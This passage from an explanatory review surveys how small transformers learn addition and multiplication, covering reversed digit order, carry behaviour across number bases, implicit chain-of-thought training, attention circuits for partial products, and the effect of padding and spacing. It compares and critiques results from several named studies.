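The accounts differ on where the model adds the digits. Kruthoff also trained models that write their answers one digit at a time, as Quirke and colleagues' models do. In Kruthoff's models, the first layer adds each column's digits at the positions of the second number, and the second layer retrieves the results when they are needed. In Quirke and colleagues' models, the first layer labels the columns mostly while the model processes the question, but it computes the Base Add result from the raw digits when the model writes the answer. Both descriptions can be true of their own models,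 since both methods give correct sums and the models differ in size and in the length of their numbers.

The layout also varied across Kruthoff's own models. In one run with less training data, the first layer had already moved the carry information between columns. In three-layer models, the decision was spread over heads in the second and third layers.

It is less clear whether a head picks out the column that decides the carry. In Kruthoff's four-digit model, the decision head attends mostly to the relevant lower column, which looks like selection. In Quirke and colleagues' models, the heads could pass on a weighted mixture of columns, and the MLP could then apply the threshold. With two or three lower columns, selecting one is nearly the same as giving it most of the weight. The two methods would be easier to tell apart in a ten-digit model, where the deciding column can be nine places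 away, but at that size Quirke and colleagues could no longer trace the carry to its source with their probes.

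## Does it matter how the numbers are written?

The deeper adders of Quirke and colleagues write the highest answer digit first, so they have to resolve the longest carry chain before they write anything. Researchers can also remove this difficulty without changing the model, by reversing the answers in the training data so that the units digit comes first. The question keeps its usual form, so 555+448=1003 becomes 555+448=3001.

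### One sum in two orders

In ordinary order, the first digit of the answer to 555 + 448 depends on all six digits of the two numbers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* that an algorithm that writes the highest digit first needs every digit of both numbers from the start, whatever their length. Their proof uses a number made only of nines. Adding 000 to 999 gives 0999, but adding 001, 010 or 100 gives an answer that begins with 1, so an algorithm that ignored any digit of the second number would sometimes be wrong.

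In reversed order, the model starts with the units, 5 + 8 = 13, and writes 3. For the tens it needs the digits 5 and 4 and the carry from the units. It can work out each carry from the column it has just answered. A column produces a carry if its two digits sum to 10 or more, and doesn't if they sum to 8 or less. If they sum to 9, it produces a carry only if it received one, in which case the model has written 0 instead of 9. In this sum the tens digits add up to 9 and the model has written 0 for them, so the hundreds receive a carry. The model never has to look back more than one column, however long the chain of carries is.

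The proof is about which digits an algorithm must read, but a transformer can already read the whole question when it reaches "=". The proof therefore doesn't show that the ordinary digit order is hard for a transformer to learn.

### How much data reversal saves

Lee and colleagues trained NanoGPT, a small open-source transformer, from scratch on sums of two numbers with up to three digits. Their model has six layers with six heads each and 10.6 million parameters. They compared plain sums such as 128+367=495 with reversed ones, which they also enclosed in dollar signs, and with two "scratchpad" formats, a form of chain of thought in which the model writes intermediate steps before the answer. The simplified scratchpad lists the answer digit and carry for each column, and the detailed one writes out every step of the schoolbook method.

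| Format | Tokens per example | Examples needed for (near-)perfect accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13 | not reached with 10,000 (about 88%) |
| Reversed | 15 | about 2,500 to 4,000 |
| Simplified scratchpad | 64 | 2,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 281 | 1,000 |

The figure for reversed order is a range because the paper gives about 2,500 in one place and more than 4,000 in another. With 10,000 examples, the reversed-order model got 99.97% of sums right. The scratchpads need fewer examples, but each is much longer. Even at 4,000 examples, reversed order takes about 60,000 tokens of training data, compared with 128,000 for the simplified scratchpad and 281,000 for the detailed one.

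The gap between 88% and 99.97% exaggerates the effect of reversal, because only the reversed sums had dollar signs around them. When Lee and colleagues put dollar signs around the plain sums too, accuracy rose from 88.17% to 97.76%, which closed most of the gap. Padding the numbers with zeros to a fixed length worked equally well. With dollar signs around both kinds of sums, reversal still cut the error rate from 2.24% to 0.03%.

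The choice of training sums also affected accuracy. Random sampling produces few short numbers and few sums in which every column carries. Balancing the training sums by number of carries raised accuracy on three-carry sums from 95% to 98% in plain, zero-padded format.

Reversal helped more as the numbers got longer. As sums grew from 5 to 7 to 10 digits, models trained on the plain format needed more examples, while models trained on the reversed format needed roughly the same number. One would expect this if the reversed model only has to learn a rule about neighbouring columns.

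Another experiment shows more directly what the reversed model had learned. Lee and colleagues replaced the first two digits of a three-digit answer with random wrong ones and had the model predict the third. Its prediction was right 81% of the time and never off by more than 1, so it always added the column's own digits correctly and made mistakes only with the carry. In principle, it needs the digit just written only when the previous column sums to 9, about one time in ten, but it failed 19% of the time, so it seems to rely on that digit more than it has to.

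In the same test, the plain model got the third digit right only 50% of the time. This is the units digit, which never receives a carry, so the earlier answer digits should not affect it. Perhaps a wrong first digit leads the model to the wrong answer length, and so to the wrong next column. When the researchers left the first digit unchanged and changed the second by 1, the plain model was right 99.85% of the time.

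The reversed model did not learn to apply one rule to every column. When the training data contained no numbers with a 5 in the units place, it got only 66% of sums with a 5 there right, compared with 77% for the plain model, although the data included plenty of fives in the tens and hundreds places.

Reversal can also lower accuracy if a model has already been trained on ordinary notation. Lee and colleagues trained the Davinci version of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, on 1,000 further examples. Reversal raised its accuracy from 34% to 81% on addition but lowered it from 85% to 66% on subtraction. The researchers suggest that the model first had to unlearn the usual order.

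### In what order do models learn the digits?

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, found that reversing the digits doesn't make a model learn the columns in the order people add them, from the units upward. They trained the same kind of NanoGPT model on a million sums of four numbers between 0 and 999 and tracked the error on each answer digit. In both orders, the model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. With reversed digits, it learned the units digit last even though it writes that digit first and needs no carry to compute it.

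The pattern also appeared with sums of two numbers, in models with up to 100 million parameters, and in a pretrained model with a billion parameters. But with two other position encodings, the model learned the three higher digits in the usual order and hadn't learned the units after two million training steps. The order also differed when Zhao and colleagues trained a model to multiply a long number by a single digit. The model learned the product's digits from both ends at once.

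They explain the order by simple correlations between input and answer digits. A larger hundreds digit in one of the four numbers makes a larger thousands digit in the answer more likely, so the model can start learning the thousands digit from one input digit at a time. It can't learn the units digit this way, because if one of the four units digits is 7 and the others are random, all ten possible units digits in the answer are equally likely.

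An input digit becomes correlated with the answer digit in its column once the carry out of that column is known. If the units column carries nothing, its total is at most 9, so a 7 among its digits means that the answer digit must be 7, 8 or 9. Zhao and colleagues measure this dependence with conditional mutual information, which here is how much knowing an input digit reduces uncertainty about the answer digit when the carry is already known. They calculated it for the training data and for the model's predictions. For each answer digit in turn, the model's value rose to match that of the data at about the time the error on that digit dropped.

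A further experiment supports this explanation, although the match alone doesn't show that the model represents the carry internally. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the model never learned any of the lower digits. The same happened in reversed order when they kept the correct answers but gave the model no training signal on the thousands digit. Random units digits did not stop it from learning the higher ones. So in reversed order, the model could learn the units digit, which it writes first, only if it was also learning the thousands digit, which it writes last.

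In these experiments the plain model learned faster than the reversed one, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues measured how many examples a model needs and gave it a few thousand, while Zhao and colleagues supplied a million and measured how many training steps it took. Sums of four numbers are also harder, since each column has four digits and can carry up to 3. Reversal may therefore reduce the number of examples a model needs without shortening training when examples are plentiful.

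The order in which a model learns the digits doesn't determine how it calculates once training is over. To see how well the finished models cope with difficult sums, Zhao and colleagues trained reversed-order models on two, three or four numbers, chose ones that got more than 97% of ordinary test sums right, and gave them three special tests:

| Test | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
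|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible carry in every column | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| Numbers that differ only in the units | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
| Sums within 2 of a multiple of 1000 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

The first row is the "hard carry" test, in which every column has to carry a 1 when adding two numbers, as in 999 + 999, or a 3 when adding four. Most of these columns would carry even without receiving a carry, so this doesn't quite test carry chains. The last row comes closer for two numbers, because when they add up to about 1000, as 890 and 109 do, the tens and the hundreds usually each sum to 9. The two-number model was weakest on this test, so reversed order hadn't made it fully reliable on chains. Some of the errors may come from how the researchers generated answers. By default, they drew each digit at random according to the model's probabilities instead of taking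 the most likely one.

### The number base and its carries

Carries also depend on the base the numbers are written in. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) studied this with a single step of the Collatz map, which takes n to n/2 if n is even and to 3n + 1 if n is odd. Halving never needs a long carry chain in the even bases used, so the difference between bases comes from 3n + 1.

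Calculating 3n + 1 from the units upward means multiplying each digit by 3 and adding the incoming carry, which is 0, 1 or 2. In base 6, the digits 0 and 1 always produce a carry of 0, 2 and 3 a carry of 1, and 4 and 5 a carry of 2, regardless of the incoming carry. A carry therefore never affects anything beyond the next column. In base 8, the digit 5 gives 15, 16 or 17, depending on the incoming carry. Two eights are 16, so the outgoing carry is 1 in the first case and 2 in the others. The carry from the digit 2 also depends on the incoming carry, and some rows of 2s and 5s can pass a change in the units all the way to the highest digit.

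The carry measure quantifies this sensitivity as how much changing the incoming carry can change the probabilities of the outgoing carry when the digit is random. The measure is 0 if the outgoing carry depends only on the digit. For 3n + 1, this happens in every base divisible by 3. In the other bases tested, the measure is 1 divided by the base.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that bases with a measure of 0 would need fewer training examples, and then counted how many different integers a transformer needed to get 90% of new ones right:

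| Base | Carry measure | Digits in 200,000 | Integers needed (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 7 | 417 and 402 |
| 12 | 0 | 5 | 1,764 and 1,638 |
| 24 | 0 | 4 | 2,047 and 2,003 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 5 | 5,115 and 5,812 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 6 | 5,934 and 6,523 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 18 | 7,451 and 7,207 |

Length can't explain this, because numbers are longer in base 6 than in base 8. Nor can some other advantage of multiples of 3, because when Gomezjurado Gonzalez replaced 3n + 1 with 5n + 1, bases 10 and 20 became the easy ones, and bases 6 and 12 became about as hard as 8 and 16. The measure doesn't explain why base 6 needs so much less data than bases 12 and 24. It also predicts only how much data a base needs, not how early a model learns it. With enough integers, models reached about 100% accuracy in every base. In bases 6 and 8, where the researcher compared training curves, models with enough data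 learned to handle new integers about as soon as they had fitted the training set.

No base rules out long carry chains when adding two numbers. In base b, b of the b² possible digit pairs sum to b − 1 and so pass on an incoming carry. These pairs make up 1/b of the total, or 1/10 in decimal. A larger base makes long chains rarer, but it also gives the model more digit pairs to learn.

### Is reversal necessary?

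Small transformers can add accurately without reversed order, as Quirke and colleagues' two-layer models do. The plain model that stalled at 88% has six layers, so it had enough depth to add three-digit numbers. It more likely stalled because it had only 10,000 training examples, while Quirke and colleagues' models got new ones at every step. In another experiment by Lee and colleagues, which mixed sums with text from Shakespeare, plain addition became almost perfect with 40,000 examples when the prompt included a few sample sums.

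Reversed order should also need fewer layers. One layer was too few for long carry chains in ordinary order, but in reversed order it could in principle handle chains of any length within the trained range. Its heads would fetch the digits of the current and previous columns, and the digit just written is already at the current position. The MLP would have to distinguish ten digit sums, three cases for the previous column, and whether the last digit written was 0, which makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. The MLP in Quirke and Barez's one-layer adder receives just as many. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested this, since all their models have at least six layers.

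Reversed order alone doesn't get models beyond the lengths they were trained on, even though a rule that looks back only one column should work for numbers of any length. Lee and colleagues trained a reversed model on one-digit and three-digit numbers, and it failed on four-digit numbers and even on two-digit ones. In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained models on 100,000 sums of four-digit or five-digit numbers with reversed answers. The models learned to add numbers of the trained length or shorter, but not longer. They used absolute position encodings, which give each place in the sequence its own vector, so they didn't learn how to handle columns that never appeared in training.

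## How does a transformer that multiplies correctly do it?

With reversed digits, an adding model can work out each carry from the column it has just answered. Multiplication is harder because most columns require adding several products, and the carries can be much larger than 1. Bai and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers. A model trained the ordinary way got about 1% of the answers right, while one of the same size trained with a different method got all of its test questions right. The researchers then examined the successful model's internals to see how it multiplied.

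### Columns in a product

Long multiplication breaks a product into partial products, each of which multiplies one digit of the first factor by one digit of the second. The partial product aᵢ × bⱼ belongs in column i + j, since tens times hundreds, for example, gives thousands. The column sum sₖ is the total of all partial products aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k. As in addition, let cₖ be the carry that arrives in column k, with c₀ = 0. The running value of the column is then

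vₖ = sₖ + cₖ

The answer digit is vₖ mod 10, and the carry into the next column is vₖ / 10, rounded down. For 47 × 86 = 4042 the work looks like this:

| Column | Partial products | Column sum | Carry in | Running value | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 7×6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 (tens) | 4×6 + 7×8 | 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 4×8 | 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
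| 3 (thousands) | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The tens column sends a carry of 8 to the hundreds. With four-digit factors, carries can reach 35, as in 9999 × 9999. The three labels that are enough for addition (carry, no carry, and "depends on the column below") can't describe such carries.

The middle digits also depend on far more of the input. Two four-digit numbers have 16 partial products, which fall into columns 0 to 6 in groups of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The four in column 3 involve all eight input digits, and the carry into that column depends on the six partial products in columns 0 to 2. A column in an addition problem has only two digits of its own and a carry of 0 or 1.

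Writing the answer in reverse still helps, though less than in addition. In 47 × 86, the tens sum is 80 and the tens digit is 4, so the carry into the tens must be 4, 14, 24 or 34. The units sum of 42 rules out all but 4. This check works in every column for four-digit factors, because the sum of the column below always narrows the carry to at most five consecutive values. A model can therefore find the next digit from the last digit it wrote and the sums of three columns, though those columns can contain up to ten partial products.

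### Training with steps that disappear

Bai and colleagues trained two-layer models with four heads per layer on 80,800 examples, about a thousandth of the 81 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. They reversed the digits of both factors and the product. They trained the successful model with implicit chain of thought, giving it written steps at first and gradually removing them.

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, introduced the idea in a more complicated form. They trained one model to predict the internal states of another that wrote out its steps. The simpler version that Bai and colleagues used comes from Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. It deletes the written steps from the training examples, starting on the left, until only the question and the answer remain. For 12 ×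 34 = 408, the steps are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. With all digits reversed, the training examples change like this:

| Stage | Question | Written steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 × 43 | 84 + 063 | 804 |
| 1 | 21 × 43 | 4 + 063 | 804 |
| 2 | 21 × 43 | + 063 | 804 |
| 3 | 21 × 43 | 063 | 804 |
| 4 | 21 × 43 | 63 | 804 |
| 5 | 21 × 43 | 3 | 804 |
| 6 | 21 × 43 | none | 804 |

At every stage the model learns to write the remaining steps and then the answer. In stage 1 it must write the 4 without having written the 8, but the rest of the task hardly changes. For four-digit factors the steps take up 46 tokens. Bai and colleagues removed eight tokens in each epoch (one pass through the training data), so the steps were gone after about six epochs, and the model converged after 13.

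Small changes in training can make the method fail. Deng and colleagues, who developed it on pretrained language models, needed two precautions for seven-digit factors. They reset the optimizer, which keeps running statistics about past gradients, whenever they removed another token. They also deleted one or more extra tokens about 2% of the time, which gave the model some practice at the next stage. Leaving out either precaution made accuracy fall to zero partway through training, and it did not recover. Deleting 16 tokens per epoch instead of eight also failed, and deleting from the right worked much worse than deleting from the left. With nine-digit factors, one model solved the task and another, trained identically except for the random seed, didn't.

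Proofs about a simpler task, parity, partly explain why it helps to train with written steps that are later removed. In the parity task, a model must say whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd, without being told which bits count. Knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer, so training on answers alone provides little guidance. Written steps that add one bit at a time are much easier to learn. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn parity with such steps and keep the ability as they are removed one by one. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for transformers with several layers when the steps are removed in chunks. Neither proof covers multiplication, but the middle digits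 of a product resemble parity in that knowing a few input digits helps little in predicting them.

The detour can also reduce accuracy. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers on simple step-by-step tasks, such as keeping a running total mod n, accuracy on unusual inputs fell as more steps disappeared. Bai and colleagues tested their multiplier on 1,000 held-out questions. A perfect score on so few is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.3%, so the evidence for exactness is much weaker than for the best adders, which researchers tested on a million questions each.

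### Storing and fetching partial products

Take 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, and suppose the model is about to write the hundreds digit, 9. It needs the three partial products of the hundreds column, which are 3 × 5 = 15, 3 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 0 = 0, and the carry of 1 from the tens. Together they give a running value of 19. According to Bai and colleagues, the two layers divide this work as follows:

1. In the first layer, heads at earlier tokens each attend to a pair of digits, one from each factor. Each of these tokens then stores information about its pair. No token can read ahead, so the storing token must be the later of the two digits or come after both.
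2. In the second layer, heads at the current position attend to the tokens that store the pairs needed for the hundreds digit and fetch their contents.
3. The model then turns what the heads have fetched into the digit 9.

The connections for each answer digit form a tree, with that digit at the root, the storing tokens as branches and the digits of the question as leaves.

Two rounds of attention help here because a head outputs a weighted mixture of everything it attends to. If a single head mixed all eight digits, the next MLP would have to identify which digits to multiply together. Pairing the digits first avoids this.

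The circuit gathers partial products by column, so the model is not simply carrying out the written steps internally. Those steps work row by row, multiplying the whole of 8331 by 5, then by 10, and so on, and keeping a running total. Tsilivis and colleagues found something similar in their simpler tasks, where wide models learned to do without the steps more reliably than deep models of the same size. If each written step became a layer, we would expect the deep models to do better.

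### How the model represents a pair of digits

A first-layer head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted sum of their vectors. Each of the two digits has ten possible vectors, so there are 100 possible sums. Mathematicians call the set of these sums a Minkowski sum. If one digit has a much larger weight than the other, the 100 sums form ten clusters, one for each value of the heavier digit, and the lighter digit determines the position within the cluster.

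Bai and colleagues say that the heads implement partial products in this way, but adding two vectors doesn't multiply two digits. The sum encodes which two digits to multiply, and a later nonlinear part of the network, most likely an MLP, still has to map them to their product, such as 3 and 5 to 15.

The digit embeddings form the pentagonal prism described earlier. To test this, Bai and colleagues fitted the embeddings with six components, consisting of a constant and the waves that make up the prism and a ten-mark clock. These explained 84% of the variation (the median over the embedding's dimensions). Six components would explain about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers, so the fit is clearly better than chance. The researchers also report a perfect fit after adding the remaining waves, but that isn't evidence for the prism because the full set of waves can fit any ten numbers.

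The researchers also used linear probes to read the running value from the second layer, which worked on the model trained with implicit chain of thought but not on the model with ordinary training. They then measured how strongly each digit of the question affects each digit of the answer, and only the successful model had the dependencies that multiplication requires.

### Why ordinary training gets stuck

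The model with ordinary training had the same architecture and was trained on the same questions and answers, but never saw any written steps. It got about 1% of answers completely right and about 81% of individual digits. These figures were the same after 60 epochs. Accuracy was just as low on the training examples, so the model had failed to fit them rather than memorised them.

Bai and colleagues tracked the loss for each answer digit. The model learned the units, the tens and the highest digit, but never learned to calculate the middle digits. The units digit depends on a single partial product and the tens digit on three. The highest digit can depend on every digit of both factors, but their leading digits usually determine it. These three digits make up only 37.5% of the answer, so the model must also have got many of the others right. It may have estimated some of them, since the leading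 digits of the factors also help predict the second-highest digit.

A 12-layer model with eight heads per layer did no better, getting 1% of answers and 80% of digits right. Its middle digits showed the same pattern, so a lack of layers can't explain the failure. Bai and colleagues conclude that training gets stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights helps, before the model learns to connect the middle digits to the parts of the question they depend on.

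To test this explanation, the researchers gave the two-layer model extra guidance during training but no written steps. They attached a linear predictor to each of two heads in the second layer and trained it to output the running value of the column the model was about to answer. In 8331 × 5015, for example, the predictors should output 19 at the hundreds digit. The squared error of these predictions, averaged over the two heads and the eight answer digits, was added to the usual loss as an auxiliary loss. The model doesn't use the predictions to write its answer, but reducing their error pushes the heads toward gathering the right partial products.

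With this addition, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. It learned the units, the tens and the highest digit first, as before, and then the rest, with column 5 last. Two layers are therefore enough, and the original model lacked a training signal that led it to the solution. But providing that signal requires someone to know that the running value is a useful intermediate result and to calculate it for every column of every training example. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the fix is specific to this task.

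The new model's circuit also differs somewhat from the earlier one. Its first layer forms a similar tree of digit pairs, but one head in the second layer attends to all the digits needed for an answer digit at once. Training can evidently produce more than one circuit that gathers the same information.

A University of Chicago article about this research claims more than the experiments show. It says the model stays stuck however long it trains and however large it gets, because its architecture can't store and retrieve intermediate results. But the successful models had the same architecture, and Bai and colleagues tried only two model sizes and one set of training examples. Deng and colleagues trained a pretrained 12-layer model on ten times as many examples, without written steps, and it got 29% of four-digit products right. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry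 Propagation Learnable*, reached 89% from random weights, also without written steps, by putting a space between the digits.

### Is distance the real obstacle?

Bai and colleagues call the missing connections long-range dependencies, because a middle digit of the answer depends on many digits spread across the question. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line and aren't part of multiplication itself. Wei arranges the partial products of two binary numbers in a grid. Adding the columns and passing on the carries then takes many small steps, each involving only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters, which repeatedly updates every cell from its neighbours, learned the update rule from numbers of two to six bits and made no errors in tests on much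 longer numbers.

Wei also trained transformers on the same grid. They learned to predict a single update perfectly but failed on longer numbers, where they had to apply the update many times. So even in Wei's experiments, putting neighbours next to each other did not make multiplication easy for a transformer.

The small network is also given every partial product in its input, can take as many steps as the numbers require, and is trained on the correct result of each step. A two-layer transformer that reads the digits in a row has to find the pairs of digits itself and combine them in two rounds of attention. Wei's argument is a fair objection to the idea that multiplication is inherently long-range, but it doesn't conflict with the explanation of why these transformers failed.

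### What happens to the carry?

Bai and colleagues only partly reverse-engineered their model. The attention patterns show where the model brings pairs of digits together and which tokens the second layer reads. They don't show how the model multiplies each pair, adds the products in a column, or includes the carry. The probes found the running value, which already contains the carry, but they don't show how the model calculates this value or whether it uses it.

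The model that Satariyan and colleagues trained with spaces between the digits gives better evidence about the carry. It has six layers with four heads each, was trained on a million examples, and writes the highest digit first. In three runs with different random seeds, it got 89%, 80% and 78% of products right, so it is less accurate than the model Bai and colleagues studied.

A transformer predicts each token from the position before it, so this model predicts each answer digit at the preceding space. Satariyan and colleagues examined the internal states at these spaces. For column 3, the states after the fourth layer formed a ring, and a state's position around the ring corresponded to the incoming carry, from 0 to 30. After the last layer, the states were grouped by answer digit instead of by carry.

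The researchers applied activation patching to test whether the model uses this information. They paired questions with different carries into column 3 but the same or nearly the same column sum. They then copied the internal state at the space before the digit from one question's run into the other's. If the state contains the carry, the answer digit should shift by the difference between the two carries.

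When the carries were 5 and 10, copying the state after the first or second layer had little effect. Copying it after the third layer produced the expected digit in 46% of cases, after the fourth in 67%, and after the fifth in 84%. From the third layer on, copying the state at any other position had almost no effect. In a second test, with other pairs of carries, copying shifted the model's original digit by the right amount in 95% to 100% of cases.

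These results are stronger evidence than probe results because changing the state changed the answer. But they don't show whether the state holds the carry or the running value, which is the column sum plus the carry. The paired questions had the same column sum, so a state that held the running value would have produced the same results. The spaces may therefore hold the running value, which Bai and colleagues found with their probes.

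The carry into column 4 takes a different route. Copying the state at column 4's own space had no effect through the fourth layer, but copying the state at the space before column 5 after the third and fourth layers affected column 4's digit in 36% to 39% of cases. The model writes column 5 first, and it needs the carry into column 4 to do so because that carry helps determine the carry into column 5. It apparently works out the carry into column 4 at the space before column 5, then passes it to column 4's own space. By the fifth layer, copying the state at column 4's own space produced the expected digit in 15% of cases.

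The model learned the digits from the outside in, with columns 3 and 4 last, and most of its remaining errors are in those two columns. The wrong digits are nearly always too high or too low by 1. A carry that is off by 1 would cause this, but so would a small error in the digit itself, because the model arranges the digits in order around a circle. Satariyan and colleagues don't know how the model calculates the carry or which heads pass it from one position to the next.

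## Can format and training data alone make multiplication learnable?

Bai and colleagues' models failed to learn four-digit multiplication from questions and answers alone, whether they had 2 layers or 12. This could be a limit of transformers or a problem with the training. Other groups have changed only how the numbers are written or which products they trained the model on, and some of their models got nearly every product right.

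### Multiplying by one digit

In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) started with an easier task, multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit. Each column then has at most one partial product and a carry of up to 8. A one-layer transformer with three heads got 89.8% of these products right when it wrote the highest digit first, and 99.3% when it wrote the units first.

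In ordinary order, the three heads read three neighbouring digits of the long factor, so the model misses the effect of carries that start in lower digits. In reversed order, one head mostly reads answer digits the model has already written. For example, 47134 × 9 = 424206 shows why this helps. The units give 36, so the model writes 6 and carries 3. The tens give 27 + 3 = 30, so it writes 0. To find the carry into the hundreds, it needs only the tens product, 27, and the 0 just written. Since 27 ends in 7, a written 0 means that 3 was carried in, so the total is 30 and the next carry is 3. In principle, as in reversed addition, the model never has to look back more than one column.

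Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, tested the roles of the three heads in the reversed model by ablating them one at a time. Removing one head raised the loss on plain digit products from about 0 to 5.6, while removing either of the others raised it to at most 0.6. A second head mattered most for direct carries and the third for carries that pass through several columns. The roles are less distinct for carries, because removing either of the other two heads still raised the loss on direct carries to about 1.0 or 1.3, a typical probability of only 28% to 38% for the correct digit.

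### Where partial products overlap

One-layer models often got a digit wrong when its column contained more than one partial product. Qiu and colleagues showed this with multipliers such as 30007, in which only the first and last digits can differ from 0. Multiplying by the 7 fills columns 0 to 5 of the answer, and multiplying by the 3 fills columns 4 to 9, so the two partial products overlap only in columns 4 and 5. With reversed answers, accuracy was 34% in column 4 and 43% in column 5, but at least 96% in every other column.

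When all five digits of the multiplier could vary, the model got no products right. It still got the units digit right every time and the highest digit 99.5% of the time. In the six middle columns, its accuracy was between 9.5% and 13.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With only one layer, the MLP has to multiply several pairs of digits and add the results in a single step.

### More layers, reversed answers and easy examples

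For products of two five-digit numbers, Qiu and colleagues tried adding layers, reversing the answers, and using a larger share of easy examples. In an easy example, at most one digit of the multiplier is nonzero, as in 57257 × 00400. Such examples show the model a single partial product and its carries, with no other partial products to add.

Reversal alone and easy examples alone each left accuracy at 0%. More layers alone gave 1.6%, and more layers with reversal gave 8.7%. Combining all three raised accuracy to 99.9%. Too many easy examples lowered accuracy, because the model trained on too few hard products.

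Depth and digit order affected each other strongly:

| Layers | Highest digit first | Units first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 79.1% | 99.9% |

These models almost certainly trained with extra easy examples, since depth and reversed digits gave only 8.7% accuracy without them. A four-layer model that wrote the units digit first was more accurate than a twelve-layer model that wrote digits in the ordinary order. The depth a model needs also depends partly on its training, since Bai and colleagues' two-layer model learned four-digit products once it had enough guidance.

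The 2026 follow-up attributes 79.1% to depth alone and 99.9% to depth with reversal, and doesn't list easy examples among the changes. Both figures match the 12-layer results from 2024. The most likely explanation is that they come from the same models or the same training mix, so they aren't good evidence that easy examples are unnecessary.

The follow-up also tested a one-layer model that wrote out the product for each digit of the multiplier before the answer. It got 80.2% of five-digit products right, or 99.6% with the answer's digits reversed. In division, reversing the answer lowered a deeper model's accuracy from 65.1% to 30.1%, as one would expect, because long division starts with the highest digit.

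Written steps don't help much if a single step is too large. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained six-layer models first on ordinary text and then on worked arithmetic. The models never got more than 8% of multiplications right. They usually computed the single-digit products correctly, but the last step required them to add as many as nine numbers at once. The steps must also be common enough in the training data. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports that multiplication accuracy stayed near 0% throughout next-token training when only a small share of the examples included written steps.

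### Padding and one-digit factors

In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) had already trained a transformer to multiply accurately without written steps. The 12-layer model started from random weights and made 300 passes over a set of 300,000 products. Both factors had one to five digits, with every length equally likely.

In ordinary notation, the model got 1% of products of two five-digit numbers right. Reversing the answer raised this only to 2%. Padding the factors and the answer with zeros to a fixed length raised it to 59%, and reversing and padding together raised it to 100%. Without padding, the positions of the multiplication sign and of each column's digits depend on the lengths of the numbers, so the model must locate them before it can calculate. Padding fixes these positions, so the model can use one rule for every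 example.

The same recipe worked for longer numbers. After training on factors of up to 15 digits, the model got at least 99% of products right for every pair of lengths up to 12 digits, and 84% for two 15-digit numbers. With factors of up to 20 digits and still only 300,000 training examples, it failed on much shorter products too, getting only 12% right for products of four-digit and five-digit numbers. Shen and colleagues did not tune the training for this case. They tested only 100 products for each pair of lengths, so even a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

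Even with padding and reversal, training examples with one-digit factors were essential. Shen and colleagues varied how often these examples appeared in training sets with factors of up to ten digits. When about 8% of the examples contained at least one one-digit factor, the model got 97% of products of two ten-digit numbers right. At about 4%, it got none right, though it still got 97% of products of two five-digit numbers right. With no one-digit factors, it got every product of two four-digit numbers wrong.

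This could also help explain why depth and reversal, on numbers of fixed length, gave 8.7% in Qiu and colleagues' study and 100% in Shen and colleagues'. A problem with a padded one-digit factor, such as 00007, is an easy example in Qiu and colleagues' sense. About 36% of the training examples in Shen and colleagues' five-digit experiment had at least one such factor. Qiu and colleagues drew every digit at random, so multipliers with only one nonzero digit were very rare unless the researchers added them deliberately.

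Easy examples can also help by showing how an easy problem relates to a harder one. In another experiment without padding, Shen and colleagues replaced the second factor with its last digit in a third of the examples, so that 65125 × 15306 became 65125 × 6. The model then got 17% of five-digit products right. Next they kept the full second factor in those examples but used a different operation sign, which meant "multiply by the last digit only". The answers to those examples were the same as before, but they now appeared with the whole problem, as the first row of its long multiplication. Accuracy on five-digit products rose to 98%, but accuracy on six-digit products was 0% in both versions.

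### A space between the digits

Satariyan and colleagues come closest to isolating a single change in format. With a space token between the digits of its zero-padded numbers, their model got between 78% and 89% of four-digit products right in three runs. Without the spaces, it got 1% right, and its predictions of the middle digits never improved much during training.

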